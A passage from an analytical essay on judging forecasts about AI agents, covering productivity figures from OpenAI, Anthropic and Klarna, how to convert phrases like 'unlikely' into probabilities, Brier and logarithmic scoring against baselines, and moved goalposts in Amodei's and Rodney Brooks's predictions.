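The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases are both correct and compatible, because they measure different steps of software development. An optimist can quote the first figure and a skeptic the second without either refuting the other.

Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people still have to review code and prepare releases, so those stages hold up the rest. They model each stage as a combination of what comes from the stage before and the human effort added to it. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, meaning not at all easily. If the two have equal weight and both start at 1, the output *Y* from an amount of code *X* and human effort *H* is:

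*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by just under 26%, and adding even more code barely raises it further. The equal weights are only for illustration, but output would have a ceiling with any weights. The ceiling would move if agents also took over reviewing, as they had begun to do at the company He and colleagues studied.

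The last step is use, which the researchers measured for new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, most sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which explanation is right. The study also leaves out software that companies make for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

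LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from the same research. It reports that agents working alongside programmers led to 741% more code but only 20% more releases. Unless the developers worked at least 20% longer, 20% more releases is a productivity gain, and a large one compared with what most office software delivers.

### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

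AI companies also publish figures about their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

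These tasks come from people's jobs, so they are more relevant to work than most benchmarks. The results count against the claim that agents can't complete several hours of research work unaided, but they support the claim that agents still fail at most tasks longer than four hours.

But OpenAI is describing its own staff and product, and it benefits if people believe that its agents speed up research. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Staff also choose which tasks to give the agents, so the average success rate can change even if the agents don't. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were writing code for running models, the success rates above would average 52%. If staff learned to give the agents three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average would rise to about 66%. The average could also understate improvement if staff trusted newer agents with harder work. OpenAI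 did publish the poor result as well as the good one, which makes the report more believable.

Agents that complete tasks unaided may still not speed up research as a whole. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, and that OpenAI describes people as "still central to AI development". To show an overall speedup, the company would need evidence about finished research.

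Anthropic has published a figure for a later step, merging code. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa still estimates that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can do, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

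### Klarna's customer-service agent

People on both sides cite Klarna, a buy-now-pay-later company. In February 2024, it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats (reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries and resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11.

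The figure of 700 depends on how Klarna converts chats into jobs. If each of the 2.3 million chats had taken one person 11 minutes, handling them all would have required about 2,600 people working 160 hours a month. The figure makes sense only if staff handle several chats at once or spend much less than 11 minutes on each. It is an estimate of work and doesn't mean that 700 people lost their jobs.

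Fortune (2024) reported at the launch that Klarna's assistant had already changed whom the company hired, and by December the company had stopped hiring. That month, Fortune (2024) described how Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had used an AI-generated version of himself to present the company's results, to support his claim that AI could eventually replace all jobs. Presenting results is a small part of a chief executive's work, so this was weak evidence for such a large claim.

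In 2025 Klarna scaled back its plans to replace human agents. A Forrester analyst quoted by Customer Experience Dive (2025) said the company had "overpivoted". This alone doesn't prove that the assistant failed. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. Both accounts can be true if the assistant handles routine questions and customers still want a person for the rest.

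In February 2026, Klarna reported that it had 49% fewer employees than at the end of 2022 and 104% more revenue. The assistant can't explain all of this change, because the period starts more than a year before its launch. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026), published on 1 November, lists Klarna and Ford among companies rehiring people after AI fell short. On 17 November, Klarna gave a small group of customers a new AI assistant for shopping, returns and bookings, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026).

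| Claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can't handle most of Klarna's customer-service chats | Refuted, if Klarna's figures are right |
| AI can't replace all of Klarna's customer-service staff | Still standing |
| The assistant hasn't saved Klarna money | Probably refuted, but only by the company's own estimate |
| Klarna has given up on AI | Refuted |
| AI can do every job at Klarna | Unsupported |

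Nearly all the numbers come from Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made its strongest claims. An outside audit of how many customers got their problem solved, based on a random sample of chats, would be better evidence.

### Why firms adopt bad tools and ignore good ones

A company may adopt AI to impress investors or because its competitors have, and employees may use it because they have to. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt it, according to He et al. At companies like these, a high rate of use partly measures compliance. Managers can also sincerely believe that AI tools help when they don't. The developers in METR's first trial would have recommended tools that were slowing them down, and a manager who relied on their opinion would have bought more.

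Companies can also ignore tools that work. They may have old software, strict rules about customers' data, or no one with time to reorganize the work. A study by He and colleagues compares AI with the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only when firms also changed how people worked and trained them in new skills. At the company they studied, a one-month trial would have shown a gain of about 12%, and a manager who wanted a doubling might have cancelled it. A skeptic could then have cited the cancellation as evidence that AI doesn't help programmers.

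Adoption figures are therefore most useful for claims about adoption. If someone said in 2023 that no large company would let AI handle most of its customer-service chats, Klarna proved them wrong within months, regardless of the service's quality. For claims about ability, the scorer should give more weight to companies that still pay for a tool after a year and publish its error rate than to launch announcements.

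People's choices are also more informative when people give something up to make them. Some developers turned down $50 an hour from METR because they didn't want to work without AI. That is good evidence that they find AI valuable, though some may value easier work more than faster work.

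## Giving points for hedged and bold predictions

In January, one skeptic writes that agents will almost certainly not be booking whole holidays by December. Another says it's unlikely, and a third says it may not happen. If no agent does so by then, a scorer who marks claims only as right or wrong will give all three skeptics one point each. But a success would have counted much more against the first skeptic than the second, and the third couldn't have been wrong. To score them differently, the scorer has to turn their words into probabilities and compare those with what informed observers expected at the time.

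### What people mean by "unlikely"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the report, tells the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind and was startled when he said 65%. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

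In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

Kent proposed fixed odds for a handful of phrases. At about the same time, Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials what such phrases meant to them. Wark counted the answers as a consensus when at least 70% of them were within ten points of the most common one.

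| Phrase | Kent's proposal | Wark's consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Will | No figure | 90–100% |
| Almost certainly | 87–99% | 80–100% |
| Probably | 63–87% | 60–80% |
| Unlikely | About 25% | 10–30% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | No figure |

Interpretations vary more among the general public. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested 924 people, about half of them Australian. "Unlikely" meant 29% on average in sentences from intelligence reports and 22% on its own. Answers varied more for "unlikely" (a standard deviation of about 21 points) than for "likely" (13 points). Skeptics tend to use the negative phrases, so their scores will usually be less certain than optimists'. In medicine, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that the average meaning of "common" ranged from 34%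 in one study to 71% in another.

The scorer should therefore convert each phrase to a range rather than a single number. Reasonable choices are 2–12% for "almost certainly not", 10–30% for "unlikely" and 60–80% for "probably". Mirroring Wark's figure for "will" gives 0–10% for a flat "won't", but the range can start at 1% because a probability of zero causes a problem in one of the scores below.

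A fixed table avoids a bias that a language model would introduce when converting phrases into probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that 19 models gave for 11 phrases with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people did, but most of their numbers were higher. For "likely" and "unlikely", the difference averaged about five points. Using a model's numbers would therefore make skeptics' predictions look slightly more hedged than they were, and optimists' predictions slightly bolder.

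### What to do with "may" and "could"

Kent wanted to reserve "possible", "may", "might" and "could" for things that were neither certain nor impossible, but whose odds nobody could estimate. By that definition, "agents may never book holidays" can't be scored because it doesn't forecast how likely that outcome is.

Wark's respondents reached a consensus that "may" meant 40–60%, but not on "might", "could" or "possibly". According to Petridis and colleagues, earlier studies found that people split into two groups over "possible", one putting it near zero and the other near 50%. The human average of 37% therefore describes neither group well.

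Giving these words a number would also reward people for committing to nothing. Suppose everyone else thought a success had a 5% chance, and an optimist wrote "agents could do it this year", which the scorer read as 50%. The optimist would score far better than everyone else if it happened and lose fairly little if it didn't. The scorer should list such claims as too vague to score, whichever side made them. But "could" can also describe present ability, as in "agents could book holidays if companies let them", and the scorer can test that as a claim about what agents can do now.

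### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. A forecaster who gave that outcome 90% scores ln 0.9, or −0.11, and one who gave it 10% scores −2.30.

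Both scores reward people for stating what they really believe. If someone believes that an event has probability *q* but says *p*, the Brier score they should expect is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term doesn't depend on the probability they state, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A skeptic who believes there is a 20% chance and says so expects a score of 0.16. Saying 0% to sound tougher raises the expected score to 0.20, which is worse. Under the logarithmic score, too, skeptics expect to do best by stating the probability they believe.

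Other scores that look reasonable can reward exaggeration. If the scorer used the absolute difference between *p* and *o*, without squaring it, the same skeptic would expect a penalty of 0.32 for honestly saying 20% and only 0.20 for saying 0%.

The main difference between the two scores is how they treat extreme mistakes. The Brier score can never be worse than 1, but someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Friedman and colleagues used the Brier score as their main measure because 19% of the 888,328 geopolitical forecasts they analyzed were either 0% or 100%.

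### A bold skeptic and a 40% baseline

Neither score alone shows how bold a prediction was. A forecaster who is always 95% sure and is right 95% of the time will average a Brier score of about 0.05, while one who is always 75% sure and is right 75% of the time will average about 0.19. The second forecaster's score may be worse only because the questions were harder. The scorer can correct for this by comparing each forecast with a baseline, the probability that informed observers gave at the time.

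One skeptic said agents would "almost certainly not" book whole holidays by December. The scorer reads this as a 5% chance, while the baseline forecast was 40%.

| | No agent does it | An agent does it |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic's Brier score | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Baseline's Brier score | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Skeptic's logarithmic score minus the baseline's | +0.46 | −2.08 |

The last row comes from ln(0.95/0.60) and ln(0.05/0.40). The skeptic loses much more from being wrong than they gain from being right, which is fair because someone who says "almost certainly" should be right nearly every time. For claims like this, one wrong claim cancels out about four and a half right ones on the logarithmic score and about three and a half on the Brier score.

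If informed observers had also put the chance at 5%, the skeptic and the baseline would have the same Brier score, and the logarithmic difference would be ln 1, or zero, whatever happened. Even a correct prediction would earn no points, because it would add nothing to what informed observers already believed. A skeptic therefore can't build up a good record with obvious predictions, such as that agents won't run a hospital next month.

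Here is how other phrases do against the same 40% baseline, using the logarithmic difference:

| Phrase | Probability | No agent does it | An agent does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not | 5% | +0.46 | −2.08 |
| Unlikely | 20% | +0.29 | −0.69 |
| Probably | 70% | −0.69 | +0.56 |
| Almost certainly | 95% | −2.48 | +0.86 |

Hedging protects both sides from large losses but also makes their gains smaller. The bold optimist can win more than the bold skeptic only because 95% is further from the baseline than 5% is.

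These tables use a single number for each phrase, so the scorer should repeat the calculation at both ends of the phrase's range. With 2–12% for "almost certainly not", the skeptic gains between 0.38 and 0.49 if no agent succeeds and loses between 1.20 and 3.00 if one does. The verdict is the same at both ends, but the size of the loss is very uncertain. The Brier score for the failed prediction varies much less, from 0.77 to 0.96, so it is the safer main measure for claims made in words.

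Sometimes the verdict depends on which probability the scorer assigns to a hedged word. If the baseline is 20% and someone says success is "unlikely", reading that as 10% makes them more skeptical than the crowd, while reading it as 30% makes them less so. If no agent succeeds, they earn points under the first reading and lose points under the second. The scorer should then record that the wording was too close to the baseline to score.

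### Where baselines come from

The best baselines are forecasts that somebody collected and published before the outcome. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Some of the questions asked for probabilities, which a scorer can use directly. For example, the survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas:

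| Risk area | Median probability of a rise | Did it rise? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The average for the three settled questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters, but they show that a baseline, which only records what people expected, can be wrong. A speaker who disagrees with a bad baseline deserves the credit.

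Forecasters answered other questions with a number, such as the top score on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. The best agent had 24.5% at the time, the median forecast for the end of the year was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. Since about half the forecasters expected more than 60%, the baseline for "an agent will pass 60%" was roughly 50%. This is an approximation, because the spread of forecasts measures how much people disagreed, not how unsure each of them was. A skeptic who said agents would almost certainly not pass 60% would lose 2.30 on the logarithmic score. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. A skeptic who said agents would almost certainly not pass 88% would gain 0.64.

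A skeptic's credit also depends on who the forecasters were. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and Epoch AI suggests that they were more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else. A skeptic gets more credit for disagreeing with a group like this. If these forecasters gave an event 60% and a broader group would have given it 30%, a correct "almost certainly not" would earn 0.86 against these forecasters but only 0.31 against the broader group. The scorer should say whose forecast the baseline is and, if possible, try another. This group's forecasts weren't always too high, though. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion.

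Prediction markets, where people trade on whether events will happen, are another source. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from US intelligence reports with those of a market run inside the intelligence agencies and found the market more accurate. But *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) reanalyzed the data and found that five analysts forecasting on their own did about as well as the market, with an average Brier score of 0.194 against 0.188. If no market covered a question, probabilities that a few informed people wrote down at the time may be nearly as good.

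If nobody recorded a forecast, as is often the case, the scorer can estimate a baseline from what people knew at the time, for instance by extending a benchmark's past trend or by counting how many similar tasks agents had mastered in earlier years. If that doesn't work, showing several baselines is better than inventing one. For a correct "almost certainly not", baselines of 20%, 50% and 80% give gains of 0.17, 0.64 and 1.56 on the logarithmic score. Readers can then see that the prediction was right, but that nobody knows how bold it was.

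### Scoring "never" and "not before 2030"

A claim that agents will *never* do a task has no deadline, but a scorer can give it credit for each year in which no agent succeeds. The amount depends on the baseline's yearly risk, which is the chance that an agent will first succeed in a given year if none has succeeded before. If informed observers thought there was a 67% chance that an agent would do the task within five years, the yearly risk was about 20%, because 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

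Taken literally, "never" means 0%, and the speaker would lose infinitely many points after a single success. A more generous reading is 1% a year. Each year without a success then scores ln(0.99/0.80), or 0.21, and the year of the first success scores ln(0.01/0.20), or −3.00. A skeptic whose claim survives for ten years has 2.13 points. If the claim fails in the fourth year, the total is −2.36, because the gains from the first three years offset only about a fifth of the loss.

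The logarithmic score suits this job because the yearly scores add up to the score for the whole period, so the total doesn't depend on how often the scorer updates it. The 1% yearly chance of success is a judgement, and it is too high to represent "never" over very long periods, because it compounds to 63% over a century.

A prediction of "not before 2030", made at the start of 2026, covers four years. If no agent succeeds in that time, the skeptic earns 0.85 points and the claim closes. Later years don't affect the score, even if an agent succeeds in 2030, because the skeptic made no prediction about them.

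The same method works for optimists who say "soon". If the scorer reads that as a 40% chance each year, the optimist loses 0.29 points for every year without a success and gains 0.69 in the year of the first success. An optimist who says "soon" every year for a decade will end up with a poor score even if the success eventually comes.

### Half points for near misses

Some scorers give half a point when a prediction nearly comes true. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, has graded 69 of its own: 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its score is 48% if only hits count and 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

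The choice matters much more for a single year. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses. The score is 20% on the strict count, 45% with half credit for partials, and 70% if partials count as hits.

The report calls a prediction partial if it was right about the direction but failed a specific condition. For example, it may have misjudged the size of an event, named the wrong company, or set a threshold that a number approached but didn't cross. The authors grade their own predictions and tell readers to treat partials with suspicion. They publish a reason for each verdict, and they don't give credit for being early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked this as a miss a year later, although chips were at the centre of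 US export controls by 2022.

The strict figure should come first, with the half-credit figure beside it. Half points also don't fit the Brier score. If an agent books the hotel but not the flights and the scorer enters the outcome as 0.5, a skeptic who said 5% scores 0.20, while a baseline of 40% scores 0.01. This penalizes the skeptic for being bold, and it would do the same to an optimist who said 95%. It is better to score the hotel and the flights as separate yes-or-no questions, or to use the loose and strict readings set before the outcome.

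### Is it fair to give people numbers they never gave?

A skeptic might object that they wrote "unlikely" because they had no number in mind, and that the scorer is marking them on a forecast they never made.

Only one of the 303 people who replied to Wark's survey said that no number suited any such phrase, though people who dislike giving these phrases numbers may not have replied. Rounding a forecast to a phrase also seems to lose little information. When Friedman and colleagues rounded numerical forecasts to the seven ranges that US intelligence agencies use for phrases like "unlikely", the average Brier score got only 0.7% worse. Rounding them to just two categories, roughly "will" and "won't", made it 31.4% worse. The very best forecasters' scores got 6.1% worse even with seven ranges. The test doesn't cover the risk that a scorer misunderstands the speaker and picks the wrong range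 for a phrase.

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) tested that risk more directly. Several readers inferred probabilities for 237 events from 14 political forecasting documents, and other people who hadn't seen the forecasts judged what had happened. The readers agreed with each other fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70. Knowing the outcomes didn't seem to make the forecasts look more accurate. The inferred probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 12 percentage points when readers inferred them after the events and 13 when they did so beforehand.

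Stastny and Lehner's later study gives the objection more support. On 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers, the readers' numbers differed by 50 points or more. The researchers answer that a text readers interpret so differently didn't make a meaningful forecast. That is reasonable, but it supports leaving such claims out rather than averaging the readings.

Mandel raised a more serious problem, that readers' own opinions affected what they thought the reports meant. The correlation between the two was 0.52. Some of that could arise without bias, since well-informed readers and well-informed reports will often agree. But even compared with other readings of the same report, 61% leaned towards the reader's own view, when chance would give about 50%. An optimist who scores skeptics' predictions could easily misread them in the same way without noticing.

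Mandel suggests using standard numerical equivalents for each phrase instead of asking readers to interpret a whole report. With a fixed table, the scorer's opinion of AI can't affect the number, although it can still affect which sentences they choose to score. Before anyone knows the outcome, the speaker should also have a chance to replace the number with their own, or with the odds at which they would bet.

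## Changed criteria and hindsight

People can agree on a probability in advance and still change the claim it applied to. Suppose a skeptic predicts in January that no agent will book a whole holiday by December. In October an agent books one through a travel agency's website, and the skeptic replies that a real booking means dealing with the airline and the hotel separately. This is moving the goalposts, which means changing what counts as success after seeing the result and judging the original claim by the new standard.

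An honest revision starts by admitting the mistake. The skeptic could say, "I was wrong about December, but I now think the agency's website handled most of the task, so I predict that no agent will book directly with the companies by next summer." The first prediction then counts as wrong, and the second gets its own date and score.

A scorer can ask three questions to tell the two apart:

- Did the speaker state the new criterion before the result?
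- Does the speaker concede that the claim failed under the old one?
- Would the speaker have changed the criterion if the result had gone the other way?

A yes to either of the first two questions usually clears the speaker. Answering the third takes some guesswork, but the speaker's past behaviour helps. If the skeptic spent the spring sharing videos of agents failing on travel agencies' websites, then the skeptic counted those websites when agents failed on them. By the same reasoning, Cotra's "beaten in spirit" verdict on her mathematics forecast isn't suspicious, because the looser reading counted against her.

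### The AI effect

Critics of AI have long tended to decide that a task doesn't need intelligence once a computer can do it. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the same point around 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." People now call this the AI effect.

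Chess is the best-known case. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and a match in 1997, and it could only play chess. After the 1996 game, Hofstadter told the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

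Hofstadter changed his criterion after the result, but he said openly that he had believed something else before. He had also learned from Deep Blue that a machine can play superb chess without being able to hold a conversation. Some optimists drew the opposite conclusion from the match. Brooks (2025) recalls people declaring that it was "all over for humans".

The same defence gets weaker each time a critic uses it. Suppose a critic has said that five tasks need real intelligence, and programs have since done all five in ways the critic doesn't count as intelligent. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance that a run will continue, puts the chance that a sixth task will go the same way at (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 86%. The critic can still believe that machines lack intelligence, but shouldn't present the sixth task as the one that will settle the question.

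Scorers treat "the task never needed intelligence" as a separate claim, which doesn't make "AI can't do this task" correct. Critics have a stronger case if they rejected a test before any machine passed it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in January 2018 that he wished the press and researchers would stop using the Turing test, which measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. He therefore wasn't changing his criteria when he still considered the Turing test a poor one after ChatGPT's release almost five years later.

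### Dario Amodei and 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of the code. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and make the main design decisions, according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

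He didn't limit the forecast to his own company, and Fortune (2025) took it to mean 90% of all code produced. A photo caption in the same article dropped the "may" from the second half, so it read as a prediction that AI would write all code within a year.

The six months ended on 10 September. That month Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, as quoted in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025). He then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Redwood Research estimated, partly from private conversations with Anthropic staff, that AI wrote about 50% of merged code. The share was probably closer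 to 90% if single-use scripts were included.

In early 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places" and called it "a very weak criterion" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

| What "the code" covers | By September 2025 | In early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Wrong | Still wrong, with 20% to 40% at most other businesses |
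| All merged code at Anthropic | Probably wrong, at about half | Largely right |
| The code of some teams at Anthropic | Right | Right |

The figures for other businesses and the 2026 verdict on Anthropic come from Fortune (2026). The top row is the most natural reading of what Amodei said, and on that reading he was wrong. He changed the criteria by mentioning the narrower versions only after the deadline, without conceding that the broad one had failed. If AI had been writing 90% of everyone's code by September, he would have had no reason to talk about particular places.

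Amodei was right, though, to complain that people had taken him to mean that companies wouldn't need 90% of their software engineers. He had never said that, and his remarks in March about what programmers would still do are good evidence that he didn't mean it. He was also right that the share of code is a weak measure of progress. Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. But a weak target is easier to hit, so missing it counts more against a forecast.

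Redwood Research scored the forecast generously, as if it were only about Anthropic, and read "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months. Someone who had put the chance at 30% would have given 70% to what happened, against 35% for Amodei, and so would have beaten him by log₂(0.70/0.35), or one bit, on a base-2 logarithmic score. Redwood Research expected Anthropic to reach 90% between nine and 15 months after the forecast, so on this reading Amodei was wrong by months rather than years.

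### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, a skeptic, has kept a careful public record of his predictions. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are dated "by" or "no earlier than" a given year. He copies the predictions into each review and adds comments beside them. He colours a prediction green if it was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. By January 2023, 14 predictions were green and one was red (Brooks, 2023, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*).

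A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2021" is correct whether it happens in 2021, in 2060 or never, so a skeptic could easily score well with such predictions. Brooks partly guards against this. He predicted that the first freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021, and he marked that as correct. A year later, when there was still no sign of such a lane, he changed the rating to "too optimistic".

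Brooks's dates were also bold for their time. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) reproduces a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none has come true.

Marking himself "too optimistic" hurts Brooks less than it seems to, because each such mark supports his broader view that technology arrives late. He had predicted that by 2025 people would be using conversational agents that keep track of long-term context and don't fall into repetitive patterns. In January 2026 he judged that this hadn't happened, because language models still lacked a proper lasting memory. An outside judge might have marked the prediction correct, since ChatGPT could already remember things from earlier conversations, and that would have improved Brooks's score while leaving him with one less example of slow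 progress.

### Driverless taxis with remote helpers

The hardest case is Brooks's prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo was running a very similar service in San Francisco by 2024. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that it "looks and feels like" the service he had predicted, eight years early, but that people were still helping the cars remotely. He added a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the predicted one but aren't what companies had promised. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks says he wants to count his predictions as accurate in such cases.

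The new category used an older criterion. In January 2019, before Waymo had any such service in San Francisco, Brooks wrote that driverless meant "no human driver in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely". That helps his case, though he wrote it a year after the prediction and it doesn't clearly cover Waymo, whose remote staff send advice, such as telling a car to go around a parked truck, but don't steer or brake. Brooks had called his 2022 rides with a rival company, Cruise, "truly driverless", and changed his mind when Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. That change was fair, because he had learned a new fact about the cars.

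Brooks's best arguments are in the 2018 post. The prediction required arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, and Brooks reports that Waymo sometimes drops him half a block from home. He also wrote that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", and large revenues alone wouldn't show that Waymo is one. An outside judge could therefore reasonably call the prediction refuted if they read it loosely, but not if they read it strictly. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) objected that Brooks's standard was so ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. A numerical threshold, such as no more than one remote instruction per 1,000 miles, would have made the standard clearer.

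Brooks predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In 2026 he relaxed his criteria to count services with remote helpers, which makes the prediction easier to prove wrong. The change doesn't affect the result. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. But his 2032 prediction is about a single city, and counting services with remote helpers could make it wrong. A scorer should apply the same definition to both predictions.

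Brooks also settled seven predictions before their deadlines in 2026. Most of these verdicts look safe. For example, he had said that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He ruled against himself on one prediction, conceding that tourist flights to the edge of space wouldn't be happening more than once a week by 2026. But even if each verdict has a 97% chance of holding, the chance that all seven do is only 81%. An outside judge would call them provisional until the deadlines pass.

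The judge might also question Brooks's claim that "regular paying customer orbital flights" won't happen before 2027. Axiom flew paying customers to the International Space Station every year from 2022 to 2025. Brooks objects that these flights weren't really tourism because governments paid for most of the passengers, but his prediction doesn't mention tourism.

### Remembering a forecast after the event

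People can change a prediction without knowing it, because learning the outcome affects what they remember having expected. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; journal version 1975) tested this with students at two Israeli universities. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, the students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, or to work them out again if they had forgotten. The students then said which events they believed had happened.

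About three-quarters of them tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months. For events that they believed hadn't happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities, which could easily be chance. The researchers fitted a line to the typical answers for each group of events, and the lines give these figures:

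| Original probability | Remembered, if the event seemed to have happened | Remembered, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 20% |
| 50% | 73% | 39% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% |

Ordinary forgetting might pull all the answers towards the middle, but it wouldn't raise a 50% answer for one kind of event and lower it for the other.

Hindsight can distort a baseline forecast that is estimated after an agent has succeeded. Suppose informed observers gave the success a 20% chance beforehand but now remember giving it 61%. A skeptic who said 5% should lose 1.39 points relative to the baseline on the logarithmic score, but loses 2.50 if the remembered figure is used. An optimist who said 70% should gain 1.25 points but gains only 0.14. Both scores are too low because the observers now think the success was easier to foresee than they did at the time.

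Experts also misremember their forecasts once they know the outcome. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he asked them to recall their answers. The probabilities they remembered were on average 31 percentage points too high, as he and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015).

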